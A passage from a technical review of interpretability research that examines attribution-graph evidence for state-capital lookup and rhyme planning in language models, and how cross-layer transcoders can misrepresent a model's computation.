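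Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), replaces hand-picked clusters with automatically generated ones. When 14 clusters from the Austin graph were intervened on one at a time, "Austin" kept a probability of at least 99% in 12 cases. In the other two, its probability fell below 3%, but the new top answers were a pair of asterisks and the digit 0, not another capital. One of these two clusters has a label about Sacramento. Most of the clusters therefore don't seem individually necessary, and the other two may be needed for something more general than knowing about Texas.

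### Swaps compared with random sets

The largest set of swaps comes from Birardi and Paulo, who grouped features with probe prompts and tested the groups on Gemma 2 2B. They took one city from each of the 50 states and tried to change the answer from each state's capital to every other state's, for a total of 2,450 swaps. By default, they multiplied the original state's features by −2 and the new state's by 20. They let attention change in response, so the test was less likely to succeed automatically than one with frozen attention.

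Each swap had two kinds of control. One was a random set of features from outside the labelled groups, with as many features in each layer as the labelled set. The other was made up of the most influential features in the graph, regardless of label, added until their total influence matched that of the labelled set.

The labelled features produced the intended capital in 72.8% of swaps, compared with 0.7% for the random sets and 4.2% for the most influential features. But the first figure takes the best result for each pair of states, out of seven combinations of feature groups and a range of strengths. With the combination and the strength fixed, the success rates were lower:

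| Features swapped | Intended capital produced |
|---|---|
| City | 8.3% |
| State | 24.1% |
| Capital | 19.8% |
| State and capital | 43.6% |
| City, state and capital | 31.5% |

The fairest comparison for the last row is with random sets at the same fixed settings, which succeeded 4.6% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the 0.7% above, which is supposed to be the rate when each pair gets the best of three random sets and several strengths. A best-of-three rate can't be lower than the average rate of the same three sets, so either one figure is wrong or the two were scored by different rules. Whichever figure is used, the labelled features succeeded far more often than the random sets.

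The result for cities doesn't fit the graph very well. If the city's features activate the state's, swapping the city should often change the capital, but it rarely did. Birardi and Paulo think that city features represent what the model has read rather than what it should write. The default strength may also have been too high, since the searches mostly succeeded at multipliers near 2.4 or 6.9. For now, transplants in Gemma support the step from state to capital much better than the step from city to state.

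A smaller experiment compared the automatic groups with hand-made ones. A public graph with human labels exists only for the Dallas prompt, so Birardi and Paulo tried to redirect each of the other 49 states to Austin:

| Features injected | States redirected, out of 49 | Average number injected |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 | 96.5 |
| Hand-made groups | 38 | 4.0 |
| 100 most influential features | 6 | 100 |
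| Hand-made groups with shuffled labels | 0 | 3.4 |

The hand-made groups of features usually changed the answer when transplanted at about twice their normal activity. This is the best evidence of sufficiency by transplant in this case, because it took only a handful of features and no extreme steering.

In an earlier version of this experiment, the influence ranking seemed to work almost as well as the labels. The 200 most influential features appeared to redirect 82% of the states, but they still had their automatic labels, which let the search pick out the useful subsets. When Birardi and Paulo injected all 200 as one unlabelled set, the rate fell to 2%. The labelled sets still had seven attempts per swap, while the unlabelled ones had only one. But sets with shuffled labels also had seven attempts and never succeeded, so correct labels probably matter more than the number of attempts.

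### How easily an answer disappears

The random sets were nearly useless for producing a chosen answer but very good at removing the original one. Birardi and Paulo measured both effects at the default settings, on capitals and on three other kinds of question:

| Question | Original answer gone: labelled | Original answer gone: random | New answer produced: labelled | New answer produced: random |
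|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| Authors of books | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| First names of painters | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

On three of the four kinds of question, random features removed the original answer more often than the labelled ones did. In the capital swaps, the labelled features removed the answer in 93% of cases, but random features removed it in 83%, so the 93% figure alone is not strong evidence that the labelled features are necessary.

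Birardi and Paulo say this happens because ablating enough of the circuit will remove an answer, whatever the features mean. But each swap also injected features at 20 times their normal activity, which could have caused much of the damage. Running the ablation without the injection would separate the two explanations.

The Haiku experiments had no random sets of features for comparison, so the loss of "Austin" shouldn't count for much. The replacement answers are more informative, because Haiku kept naming capitals when the researchers suppressed "Dallas" but stopped when they suppressed "say a capital". Random damage would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

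### What the capital case still lacks

None of these groups ran a keep test on the capital question. Arora and colleagues measured circuit faithfulness and completeness only for subject-verb agreement. So we don't know how much of the preference for "Austin" would remain with only the 23 labelled neurons working, or even with all 257.

The swaps can't fill this gap because they leave much of the model's normal activity in place. Birardi and Paulo compared the Dallas and Oakland graphs and found 119 features that appear in both with the same label. These features account for about half of the influence in each graph and are already active before a swap begins.

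Another 29 features appear in both graphs with different labels. Fifteen of them are labelled "say Austin" in one graph and "say Sacramento" in the other. Birardi and Paulo consider each label appropriate for its prompt, but a feature that is active on both prompts can't by itself determine which city the model names, and may just promote capitals.

A simple necessity test is also missing. It would set the Texas features to zero or to an average value, without injecting any others, and compare the result with doing the same to matched random sets of features. Repeating the test with the direct path from Dallas also blocked would show what that path contributes. If the model still output "Austin" with only the Texas features removed, but not with the direct path blocked too, the direct path would be a working backup.

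### A rhyme chosen before the line

In the second case, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to continue a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Important parts of the graph for "rabbit" were at the line break, before the second line began. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which later promoted the final word. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, waiting until the end of the line to choose a word that rhymed and made sense.

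They tested this in four ways:

1. They suppressed the planned words and rhyme sounds at the line break, or injected others. This strongly changed the probability of the final word.
2. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green", a feature from another poem, at each position in turn. Only the change at the line break had an effect.
3. They made a second graph for the word "like", which showed the "rabbit" features promoting comparisons. Suppressing "rabbit" changed this part of the line to suit "habit" instead.
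4. They injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems and let the model write the whole line. It ended with the injected word in 70% of cases.

With its "rabbit" features suppressed, the model wrote "habit", which also rhymes, so those features are necessary for producing "rabbit" but not for rhyming. The position test is a good control for general damage to the model, because the same intervention had no effect anywhere else in the line.

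The 70% figure is evidence that the transplanted features are sufficient to change the rhyme. A random control matters less here than in a suppression test, because a disrupted model is unlikely to end a poem about moonlight with "rabbit". In some of the published lines, the earlier words also lead up to the new ending, as in "the meadow's verdant green". In another line, the model wrote "a timid hare" after "rabbit" was injected, so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

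The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the cross-layer transcoder had no features for the planned words, or the model didn't plan.

### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen wanted a definition that a simpler mechanism couldn't satisfy. They say that a model plans for a word or concept only if it has an internal representation that meets two conditions:

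- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept at a later position, beyond the very next token.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write a context that the word or concept fits.

Their example of the difference is again about Texas. Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas", and a representation of Austin is already active at the word "Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" after "is", the first condition holds. The second holds only if the representation also helped to produce "is". That is unlikely, because predicting "is" doesn't require knowing the capital.

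Being able to read a future word from a model's activity satisfies neither condition. Earlier researchers had trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict which animal a model would introduce in the next sentence of a story. Hanna and Ameisen repeated this and got similarly good predictions for Llama 3 8B. They then copied the activity in every layer at the end of one prompt into a prompt that led to a different animal. In every model they tested, fewer than 10% of the stories switched to the first prompt's animal, so the information the probe had found mostly didn't determine the choice.

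### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using per-layer transcoders. In the simplest task, the models completed descriptions like "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" here, the model has to anticipate "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model correctly wrote "an" more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always wrote "a".

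The small models seem to have trouble with planning rather than with working out the answer. In a similar task, they had to say how many animals were left after some had gone away. They got the number right but wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog".

All five models had at least some features for the upcoming noun. When a model had chosen the right article, the researchers set these features to zero, which made the correct article less likely, but only when it was "an". When a model had chosen the wrong article, they multiplied the features by 5, which made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Setting random features active at the same position to zero sometimes did harm too, but multiplying them by 5 never helped.

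This is the cleanest necessity test in either case, because it set the features to zero instead of a negative value and had a random control. It also shows that necessity can be limited to particular outputs. The noun features matter when the model has to produce "an" instead of its usual "a", but hardly matter when it produces "a".

A simpler explanation would be that the "accountant" feature happens to write in a direction that raises the logit for "an", with no intermediate step. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features and repeated the interventions. The effects became much weaker, and multiplying the noun features did harm as often as it helped. Most of the effect must therefore pass through other features, such as the "say a/an" features in the graph. This supports the backward condition, though the model is preparing only a single word.

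The result was more mixed when the researchers activated the noun features in unrelated children's stories. This was often enough to make the models produce the noun, but seldom enough to make them put "a" or "an" before it, the context that the backward condition requires.

### Couplets in Qwen3

To test rhyming, Hanna and Ameisen used 985 opening lines written by a larger Qwen3 model. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. Its graphs suggest it does little planning for most of the second line. Near the end of that line, "near end of line" features become active and direct attention to the end of the first line, which carries the rhyme sound to the second.

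Setting these end-of-line features to −5 times their normal activity cut the rhyming rate from 100% to below 20% in all but the smallest model. The starting rate was 100% because the test used only couplets that had rhymed. The text remained fluent, so the damage was probably specific to rhyming, although the intervention was strong steering rather than ablation.

The test for forward planning was to multiply the original rhyme's features at the end of the first line by −3 and those of another rhyme by 7. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is reasonable given that they normally rhyme only 60% of the time. The intervention also changed words in the middle of the second line, and in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models it changed them more than random sampling did.

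Steering can change a line without preparing it better for the new rhyme, so the backward condition needed its own test. The researchers removed the last word from the original line and the steered line, then had the model finish both while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have found it more easily there, but it did about equally well on both. Without steering, the model usually finished even the steered line with the original rhyme.

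So these models plan rhymes forward but show little sign of planning backward, unlike Haiku in the rabbit example. Some of this contrast may arise because researchers steered a planned word in Haiku but a sound in Qwen3. A line has to prepare for "rabbit" by mentioning something that a rabbit could be, but many lines can end in a word that sounds like "stayed". The sound features are also hard to interpret. In the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues mention that models seem to find a rhyme for "bent" by combining features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es". They can't tell whether the models work this way or the transcoder has split a single rhyme feature.

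Hanna and Ameisen found a few features that each corresponded to a particular word and became active shortly before it. Steering with them in ordinary stories sometimes gave natural phrases such as "in the night" or "a recurring dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of the steered texts contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the context to it.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method. Adding a steering vector at the end of the preceding line changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. They call such planning universal and find it in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. The disagreement is partly about the standard of proof. Hanna and Ameisen also saw the intermediate words change in their larger models, but they wanted evidence that the new words suited the new rhyme. For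 the smallest models, the results also seem to conflict, since Hanna and Ameisen found that steering changed the intermediate words of Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B no more than sampling did.

The obvious next experiment is to take the lines Haiku produced after an injection, remove the last word of each, and have Haiku complete them without steering. The lines seem to lead up to "green" or "rabbit", but Haiku was being steered when it produced them. If it also finished them with the injected word when unsteered, that would be much stronger evidence of backward planning.

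Neither group ran a keep test on rhyming. Such a test on a whole line would have to keep the planning features at the line break and the chosen features at every later position, while ablating the rest each time the model wrote a word. A smaller first test could cover only the choice of "rabbit" over "habit" at the last word, measured by a single logit difference.

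## When the replacement model takes a different route from the original

In both worked cases, researchers intervened on features in the graph. This can't reveal a step that the original model needs but the graph leaves out. Such gaps arise when the replacement model produces the right activity by a different route. A replacement model that does this lacks mechanistic faithfulness, Ameisen and colleagues' term for responding to internal changes in the same way as the original.

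### Why matching the activity is not enough

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting. Many different algorithms can sort a list, so we can't identify the algorithm from the sorted list alone. Transcoders have less freedom, because they have to match the model's activity at every layer. If two sorting algorithms always had the same contents in memory after every step, they would probably be the same algorithm. But even within a single layer, a transcoder can compute the output differently from the model.

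Olah's example is a layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A transcoder trained on random inputs easily finds these two kinds of feature. Olah then made one particular input, *p*, appear in 5% of the training data. It has a 1 in each of the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature just for this input, which adds

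$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. The original layer doesn't treat *p* specially. The extra feature forms because the sparsity penalty makes one active feature cheaper than three, and *p* is common enough for the saving to matter.

The error shows up when an input changes. Suppose λ is 1 and *b* is 2. On *p*, the extra feature correctly writes 1 in each of the first three places. If we lower the first input to 0.5, the layer outputs 0.5, 1, 1 in those places, but the extra feature writes 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. A graph based on that feature would show each output depending on all three inputs, when each depends on only one.

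*Sparse Transformer* provides similar evidence from a model whose true mechanism is known. A transcoder reproduced an MLP layer's output with a normalised error of only 0.01, but the vectors its features wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones. Autoencoder features did worse, at 0.465. So the transcoder found much of the mechanism, but less than its low reconstruction error suggests.

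### Two steps that become one

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can diverge more easily from the original model, because it can predict a late layer's output from features that read the model's state much earlier. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a network that computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Each of the network's four inputs is 1 for true or −1 for false. The researchers set the weights by hand, so they knew exactly how the network worked.

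The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1) \qquad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1) \qquad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If *a* and *b* differ, one of *e* and *f* is 1. If they match, both are 0. The neurons *g* and *h* do the same for *c* and *d*. The second layer has a single neuron, which is 1 only if both pairs differ:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The researchers trained transcoders on all 16 possible inputs. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) reproduced the two steps, with second-layer features that read only *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 32 features per layer also reconstructed everything perfectly, but with enough sparsity pressure it used no second-layer features.

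Eight first-layer features did all the work. Four of them each recognise one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and they write the final answer straight into the second layer's output. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding values. The CLT had turned a two-step calculation into a lookup table. A simplified version of the table is

$$i = \sum_{s,t\,=\,\pm 1} \text{ReLU}\big(s(a-b) + t(c-d) - 3\big)$$

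If both pairs differ, one of the four terms is 1; otherwise all four are 0. This formula gives the right answer for all 16 inputs without using *e*, *f*, *g* or *h*. The CLT's graph therefore has arrows from the inputs to both the intermediate values and the answer, but none from the intermediate values to the answer, even though the answer in the real network depends entirely on those values.

The two versions come apart as soon as something unusual happens:

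| Situation | Original network | Simplified lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1, *b* = −1, *c* = 1, *d* = −1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same input, with *e* to *h* set to 0 before the second layer reads them | 0 | 1 |
| *a* = 1.5, *b* = −1.5, *c* = 1, *d* = 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second row is an intervention on the intermediate step, and the third is an input from outside the training data.

### Why training rewards the shortcut

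Recall that the CLT's sparsity penalty uses the combined length of a feature's decoder vectors. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of *N* layers. The combined length is only √*N*, whereas *N* separate features would have a total length of *N*. The tanh function in the penalty increases the saving. With constants chosen so that one feature writing to one layer costs tanh(1) = 0.76, the costs for four layers are:

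- four separate features: 4 × 0.76 = 3.05
- one feature that writes to all four layers: tanh(2) = 0.96

Once an early feature is active, letting it write to more layers adds almost nothing to the training loss. The training objective also doesn't reward keeping the intermediate steps, so a cross-layer transcoder tends to use early features for computation that the original model does in later layers, a tendency the researchers call depth collapse.

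A lookup table can be very large and still have a small penalty, because the penalty applies only to active features. If we extend the toy network to ten XORs, the two-step method needs 21 neurons and the simplified table needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 features, but at most one of those features is active at a time. The table's size matters only if the CLT runs out of features. The researchers acknowledge that such tables may be infeasible for more complex computations, which would force a CLT to keep some of the steps.

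They suggest penalising the length of each layer's vector separately, so that the penalty for writing to *N* layers is about *N*. One commenter who had tried this on Qwen3 models saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. This may be because the tanh function levels off. In the example above, the separate lengths add up to 4, and tanh(4) is 0.999, hardly more than 0.96. Another suggestion is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. For an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to under 400, but a feature could still skip steps within its five layers.

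### Signs of the same problem in language models

Nobody knows the complete mechanism of a real language model, so the evidence from real models is indirect. The researchers trained a CLT and PLTs for GPT-2 small in the same way, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active in each layer. In the CLT, layer 0 (the first layer) often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The PLTs had similar numbers across layers, so the imbalance probably comes from the CLT and not from GPT-2.

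The study then compared graphs for Gemma 2 2B on memorised text, hand-written prompts and ordinary sentences, 45 or 60 prompts in all (it gives both numbers). It added up the positive arrows to measure how much each layer supported the top answer. Every layer contributed about equally with per-layer transcoders (PLTs), but nearly all the support came from layers 0 and 1 with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT).

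This is consistent with depth collapse but doesn't prove it. CLTs are designed to merge repeated strengthening into one early feature, which alone would move support towards the early layers. The Gemma transcoders also came from different groups, so differences in training may explain some of the gap.

Features in open CLTs write mostly to later layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured what fraction of a feature's total decoder length goes to layers after the one it reads, using CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. The fraction was generally above 0.8 for features that don't resemble any one of the model's neurons. Late layers also had a separate group of neuron-like features with a fraction of around 0.5. These figures show that CLTs use their freedom to skip layers, but they don't show which skips are legitimate.

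### Two accounts of the MIT licence

The MIT software licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with a probability near 100%. The per-layer transcoder (PLT) and cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graphs explain this prediction differently, so a reader could reach different conclusions depending on which graph they use.

In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine to produce the word. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other promotes present-tense verbs in general. The second group gets its input from the verbs already in the list and from features for software and legal text. On this account, the model uses its general knowledge of grammar, and memorisation adds a correction.

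The CLT graph also has a feature for forms of "sell" and one that is active at the commas in this list. But both connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1 that either identify particular tokens or are active almost everywhere. The researchers found no counterpart to the group for present-tense verbs. This graph suggests that the model simply memorised the text.

To check that the missing features were real, the researchers had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active where expected in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of those without. Steering the features to −0.7 times their normal activity changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up.

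The first result is better evidence than the second. The steered features are in layers 22 and 25, and layer 25 is the last of Gemma's 26 layers. Reversing a feature there that promotes present-tense verbs will make those verbs less likely, whether or not the model normally relies on that feature. The researchers acknowledge that the CLT may be right about this prompt and that the PLTs may have invented the intermediate step. To decide between the accounts, someone would have to remove the information about present-tense verbs from the original model before it reaches the late layers.

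### Does a different route matter if the answers are right?

One commenter on the study cared about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions on new kinds of input, and suggested testing the toy CLT on numbers other than 1 and −1. The simplified lookup table fails that test, as the third row above shows, but the researchers had not reported running it on their trained CLT.

Lange, one of the researchers, liked the idea but replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. One model might multiply *x* by *y* through repeated addition while another uses the method taught in school. The two would give the same answer on every input, familiar or not, but compute it differently. Replying to another comment, Lange added that perfect reconstruction isn't enough because a CLT is meant to help us learn how the original model solved the task.

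Lange's distinction is right, and it matters in practice because people use attribution graphs to decide where to intervene. An intervention creates an internal state that ordinary inputs may never produce. Two models that give the same output for every input can still give different outputs when someone switches off an intermediate step. The commenter's standard would also cover this case if interventions counted as new conditions.

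### How alike the two models respond

Ameisen and colleagues measured how differently their 18-layer model and its local replacement model respond to the same disturbance. They disturbed both models in the same way at one token position, then compared the resulting changes at each later layer. They tried three kinds of disturbance: a random direction, the pattern that a feature reads, and a change to an earlier feature. They consider the last kind closest to the model's normal activity.

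One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Even if the predicted change were rescaled to minimise the error, the error would still be 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the error at this layer seems to come from the direction of the change, not its size.

The discrepancies then compounded from layer to layer. The direction got gradually worse, while the size could become very wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the size errors arise because the local replacement model keeps its normalisation fixed, whereas the original model adjusts it. Larger CLTs did slightly worse on direction and worse on size, even though they reconstruct activity more accurately.

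These figures limit how far along a path a reader can trust the graph. The 0.72 correlation between influence and ablation effects is consistent with them, because the ablations covered only a few layers. Ameisen and colleagues say their predictions are reasonably good a few layers after a change and much worse many layers later. The comparison also leaves out attention, which they froze in both models.

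### Copenhagen, Denmark and the case for CLTs

The country analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" is an example of what a CLT can hide. In the PLT graph, the long chain of Copenhagen features also activates a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthen each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model contains this loop, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful.

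It isn't certain that the original model strengthens information over many layers, but there is good reason to expect some strengthening. In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows with each layer and normalisation then scales down everything in it, so information fades unless later layers rewrite it. If the layers only repeat the same information, one CLT feature is a reasonable summary. If the Copenhagen features also need input from Denmark features, that summary omits a cause.

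Using PLTs instead doesn't solve the problem. In the same disturbance tests, Ameisen and colleagues found broadly similar cosine similarities for PLTs and CLTs. PLTs had a lower squared error one layer after the disturbance, but in the largest PLTs the errors built up slightly faster over several layers, perhaps because the paths are longer. Olah's false memory for *p* also appeared in a single-layer transcoder, so a PLT can still misrepresent what happens inside a layer even though it can't skip one.

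### The "greater-than" circuit revisited

Researchers can partly check a replacement model against GPT-2 small on the task of choosing a later year, because earlier work identified some of the original model's method from its own neurons. Given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", certain MLP neurons promote two-digit endings above 11 and suppress those below. Their effect shifts with the starting year.

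Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a graph for this prompt from a CLT with 589,824 features. On average, 79 of them were active, and the replacement model matched the original's next token 59% of the time. The researchers took the 16 features with the strongest arrows to each of the ten most likely answers and measured how much each feature promoted every possible ending for about 100 starting years.

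| Feature | Starting years with an effect | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked for the answer 18 | nearly all, with little variation | endings above 12, and especially above 60 |
| Narrow range | 6 to 14 | endings from about 10 to 30 |
| Single year | 11 only | endings near 11 |
| Parity | odd years | even endings |
| Small numbers | below 27 | endings in the same low range |

Some of these features clearly help the model choose a later year. But the first can promote 62 even when the starting year is 90, and the last pushes in the wrong direction. The parity feature seems irrelevant to the task. In other text, it is most active just before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites in general.

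The narrow features look more like entries in a lookup table than like the original neurons. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues think this probably happens because training rewards sparsity. They see the same pattern when models add numbers. Other researchers have evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry, while attribution graphs show separate features for particular combinations of digits. Training transcoders preserves the information in the model's activity but not its geometry, so they can "shatter" a smooth structure into many pieces.

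Goodfire selected all the features from one prompt, and combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. It also measured each feature in isolation, which may not suit features that write to several layers. Since the researchers didn't intervene on the model, the differences from the neuron circuit are only a reason to suspect that the replacement model takes a different route. An ablation could test this. If GPT-2 used a separate feature for starting years near 11, removing that feature's contribution should affect those years but not 1750, whereas damaging a general mechanism should affect both.

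### How to look for a skipped step

Two common quality scores are poor guides to whether the replacement model takes the same route as the original. The first is reconstruction error, which was zero for the toy CLT. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) found that low error doesn't even guarantee the right outputs. Without a training term that helps transcoders work with later layers, reconstruction error stayed very low, but replacing some of the model's layers with transcoders changed its predictions more, especially for the final layers.

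The second score is how often the replacement model gives the same answer as the original. A high score doesn't rule out a poor transcoder, since the toy CLT agreed with its network on every input and still had no feature for the second step. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced how Qwen3 models store and retrieve facts about a user. In the smallest model, they found no causal effect from the features for storing and reading facts. They ruled out a poor transcoder as the explanation because the replacement model gave the same top answer as the original on 98.7% of prompts. They acknowledge elsewhere that their causal claims depend on how faithfully the transcoders represent the MLP layers.

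A better check compares several graphs and then tests their differences on the original model:

1. Build CLT, PLT and neuron graphs for the same prompt and the same measure.
2. Count the active features in each layer. A CLT with many in layer 0 and almost none later deserves suspicion, especially if the later layers contain clearly active neurons.
3. Look for an intermediate step that appears in the PLT or neuron graph but not in the CLT graph.
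4. In the original model, remove that step's contribution from what the later layer reads, and leave the rest of its input alone.
5. Measure both the later layer's output and the final answer.

The neuron graph is the most useful comparison because it doesn't depend on a sparsity penalty. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders (PLTs and CLTs) are both trained with one, so both could show the same lookup table even if the original model doesn't use it. Neurons are harder to interpret, but at this point the researcher only needs to check whether one particular step exists.

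Removing the contribution in step 4 is more informative than switching off a neuron everywhere. If several layers add to the same signal, switching one off will weaken the answer even though no layer depends on another. Cutting only the connection between two layers tests whether the later one depends on the earlier one. If the later layer stops contributing, it was using the earlier layer's result, and the CLT graph has left out a real step. If nothing changes, the CLT's shortcut may be right, unless another part of the model has compensated.

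In the toy network, this cut is easy because every value has its own direction in the residual stream. In a language model, the directions overlap, so removing one piece of information can damage others. A rough first check is to compare the directions in which the two layers write. Nearly identical directions suggest that the second layer is strengthening what the first layer wrote, while nearly perpendicular ones suggest that it is computing something new. In the second case, a graph with a single feature for both layers has probably merged two steps.

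## Causes that the graph does not show

An attribution graph can omit causes even when the replacement model computes its output the same way as the original model. The graph does not show why the model attended to particular tokens, features that mattered because something kept them inactive, or anything the transcoder failed to reproduce. Any of these can be central to the mechanism, but only the transcoder's failures lower the graph's scores.

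### An answer copied from the prompt

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a passage that starts with "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally" and ends with "feeling sad, Aunt". The model continued with "Sally". In the graph for this prompt, arrows run from features on the earlier "Sally" directly to "say Sally" features and to the output. The graph shows that the model copied the earlier "Sally", but not why it copied that word instead of "visiting" or "sad".

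Researchers had already explained this behaviour in much smaller models. An induction head attends to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Here the current word is "Aunt", so the head attends to "Sally", which followed it earlier. Ameisen and colleagues admit that on this prompt their method could be seen as a step backward.

The graph for a multiple-choice question was a worse failure, because the answer depends on knowledge. The question was when World War II ended, and the options were (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the prompt and to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It did not show how the model knew that 1945 was right. The researchers investigated manually and found three "correct answer" features that are active on the right option, and interventions showed that these were crucial.

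This failure shows up as a short, strong path to the output from a word in the prompt that already contains the answer. The failure is likely whenever the model has to choose between things written in the prompt. A researcher can check for it by ablating a suspected feature twice, once with attention frozen and once with attention free to change. If the answer changes only in the second run, the feature acts by changing attention, and the graph can't show that effect.

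### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

An attention head decides where to look by comparing positions. The position that will receive information supplies a query, and each position it could read from supplies a key. The head's score for a pair of positions, before the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, is

$$S = \mathbf{x}_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, \mathbf{x}_k$$

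where the two vectors are the residual stream at the query and key positions and *W*<sub>QK</sub> is a matrix of the head's fixed weights. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a remedy in July 2025 that uses this formula. They write each vector as a sum of features, plus a constant bias and an error, and multiply out:

$$S = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j \left(\mathbf{f}_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, \mathbf{f}_j\right) + \text{terms that involve a bias or an error}$$

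Here *a* and *b* are the features' activations at the query and key positions, and **f** is the direction of each feature. Suppose a query feature for "about to answer a multiple-choice question" has an activation of 2, a key feature for "correct answer" has an activation of 3, and the head's weights give the pair a strength of 0.5. The pair then adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. If either feature is off, the pair adds nothing. A pair with a negative strength lowers the score, which reduces attention to the key position.

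This explains one head's score, but a researcher also needs to know which heads carried a given arrow. In a transcoder graph that is hard to compute, because an arrow can span many layers and the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore built their graphs from autoencoder features in the residual stream of every layer, and drew arrows only between adjacent layers. The amount that head *h* contributes to an arrow from feature *s* to feature *t*, which they call its head loading, is then

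$$\text{loading}_h = \alpha_h \cdot \left(a_t\, \mathbf{d}_t\right) \cdot \left(O_h V_h\; a_s\, \mathbf{d}_s\right)$$

Here α is the head's attention weight from the target's position to the source's, **d** is a feature's direction, and the matrices *V* and *O* describe how the head transforms what it copies.

One drawback of this method is that arrows again pass through the MLP layers' nonlinear functions, which transcoders were meant to avoid. The weights may therefore be hard to interpret or hold only for the prompt being studied. Kamath and colleagues tried two alternatives that would have kept the transcoders, but reconstruction errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions. Another drawback is the number of feature pairs to rank. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions.

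### What the pairs revealed

For the second "Aunt", the heads that fetched "Sally" used queries for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. An earlier group of heads had set up this match by copying "Aunt" onto the first "Sally", where a "first name" query matched a "title before a name" key. Kamath and colleagues then steered the "name of aunt or uncle" features negatively, but only where the chosen heads used them as keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

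Getting this effect required changing between 3% and 10% of the heads. Freezing the attention of all the other heads cut the number needed by more than half, apparently because heads that are left free compensate by starting to attend to "Sally". This is direct evidence that freezing attention makes an intervention look more powerful than it is when the model runs normally.

In the World War II question, the important attention heads generally tended to attend to correct answers, especially when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers supported this by suppressing the "correct answer" feature on option B and injecting it into A or C. It is still unclear how the model worked out that 1945 was correct. In the graph, features for 1945 and for the end of the war appear to combine, but error nodes hide the inputs from other positions.

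Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" if the prompt says red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model recalls the right colour and compares it with the stated one. In both cases the deciding features received their input from fairly generic features on the word "banana", but different attention heads carried the information. "Concordance" heads attend to "banana" if the colour fits, and "discordance" heads attend to it if the colour doesn't. Replacing yellow with red in the queries of these heads was enough to turn "Yes" into "No" at moderate strength. The same heads seem to check sums such as 18+5=23. A graph with frozen attention would show similar sources leading to opposite answers without showing why.

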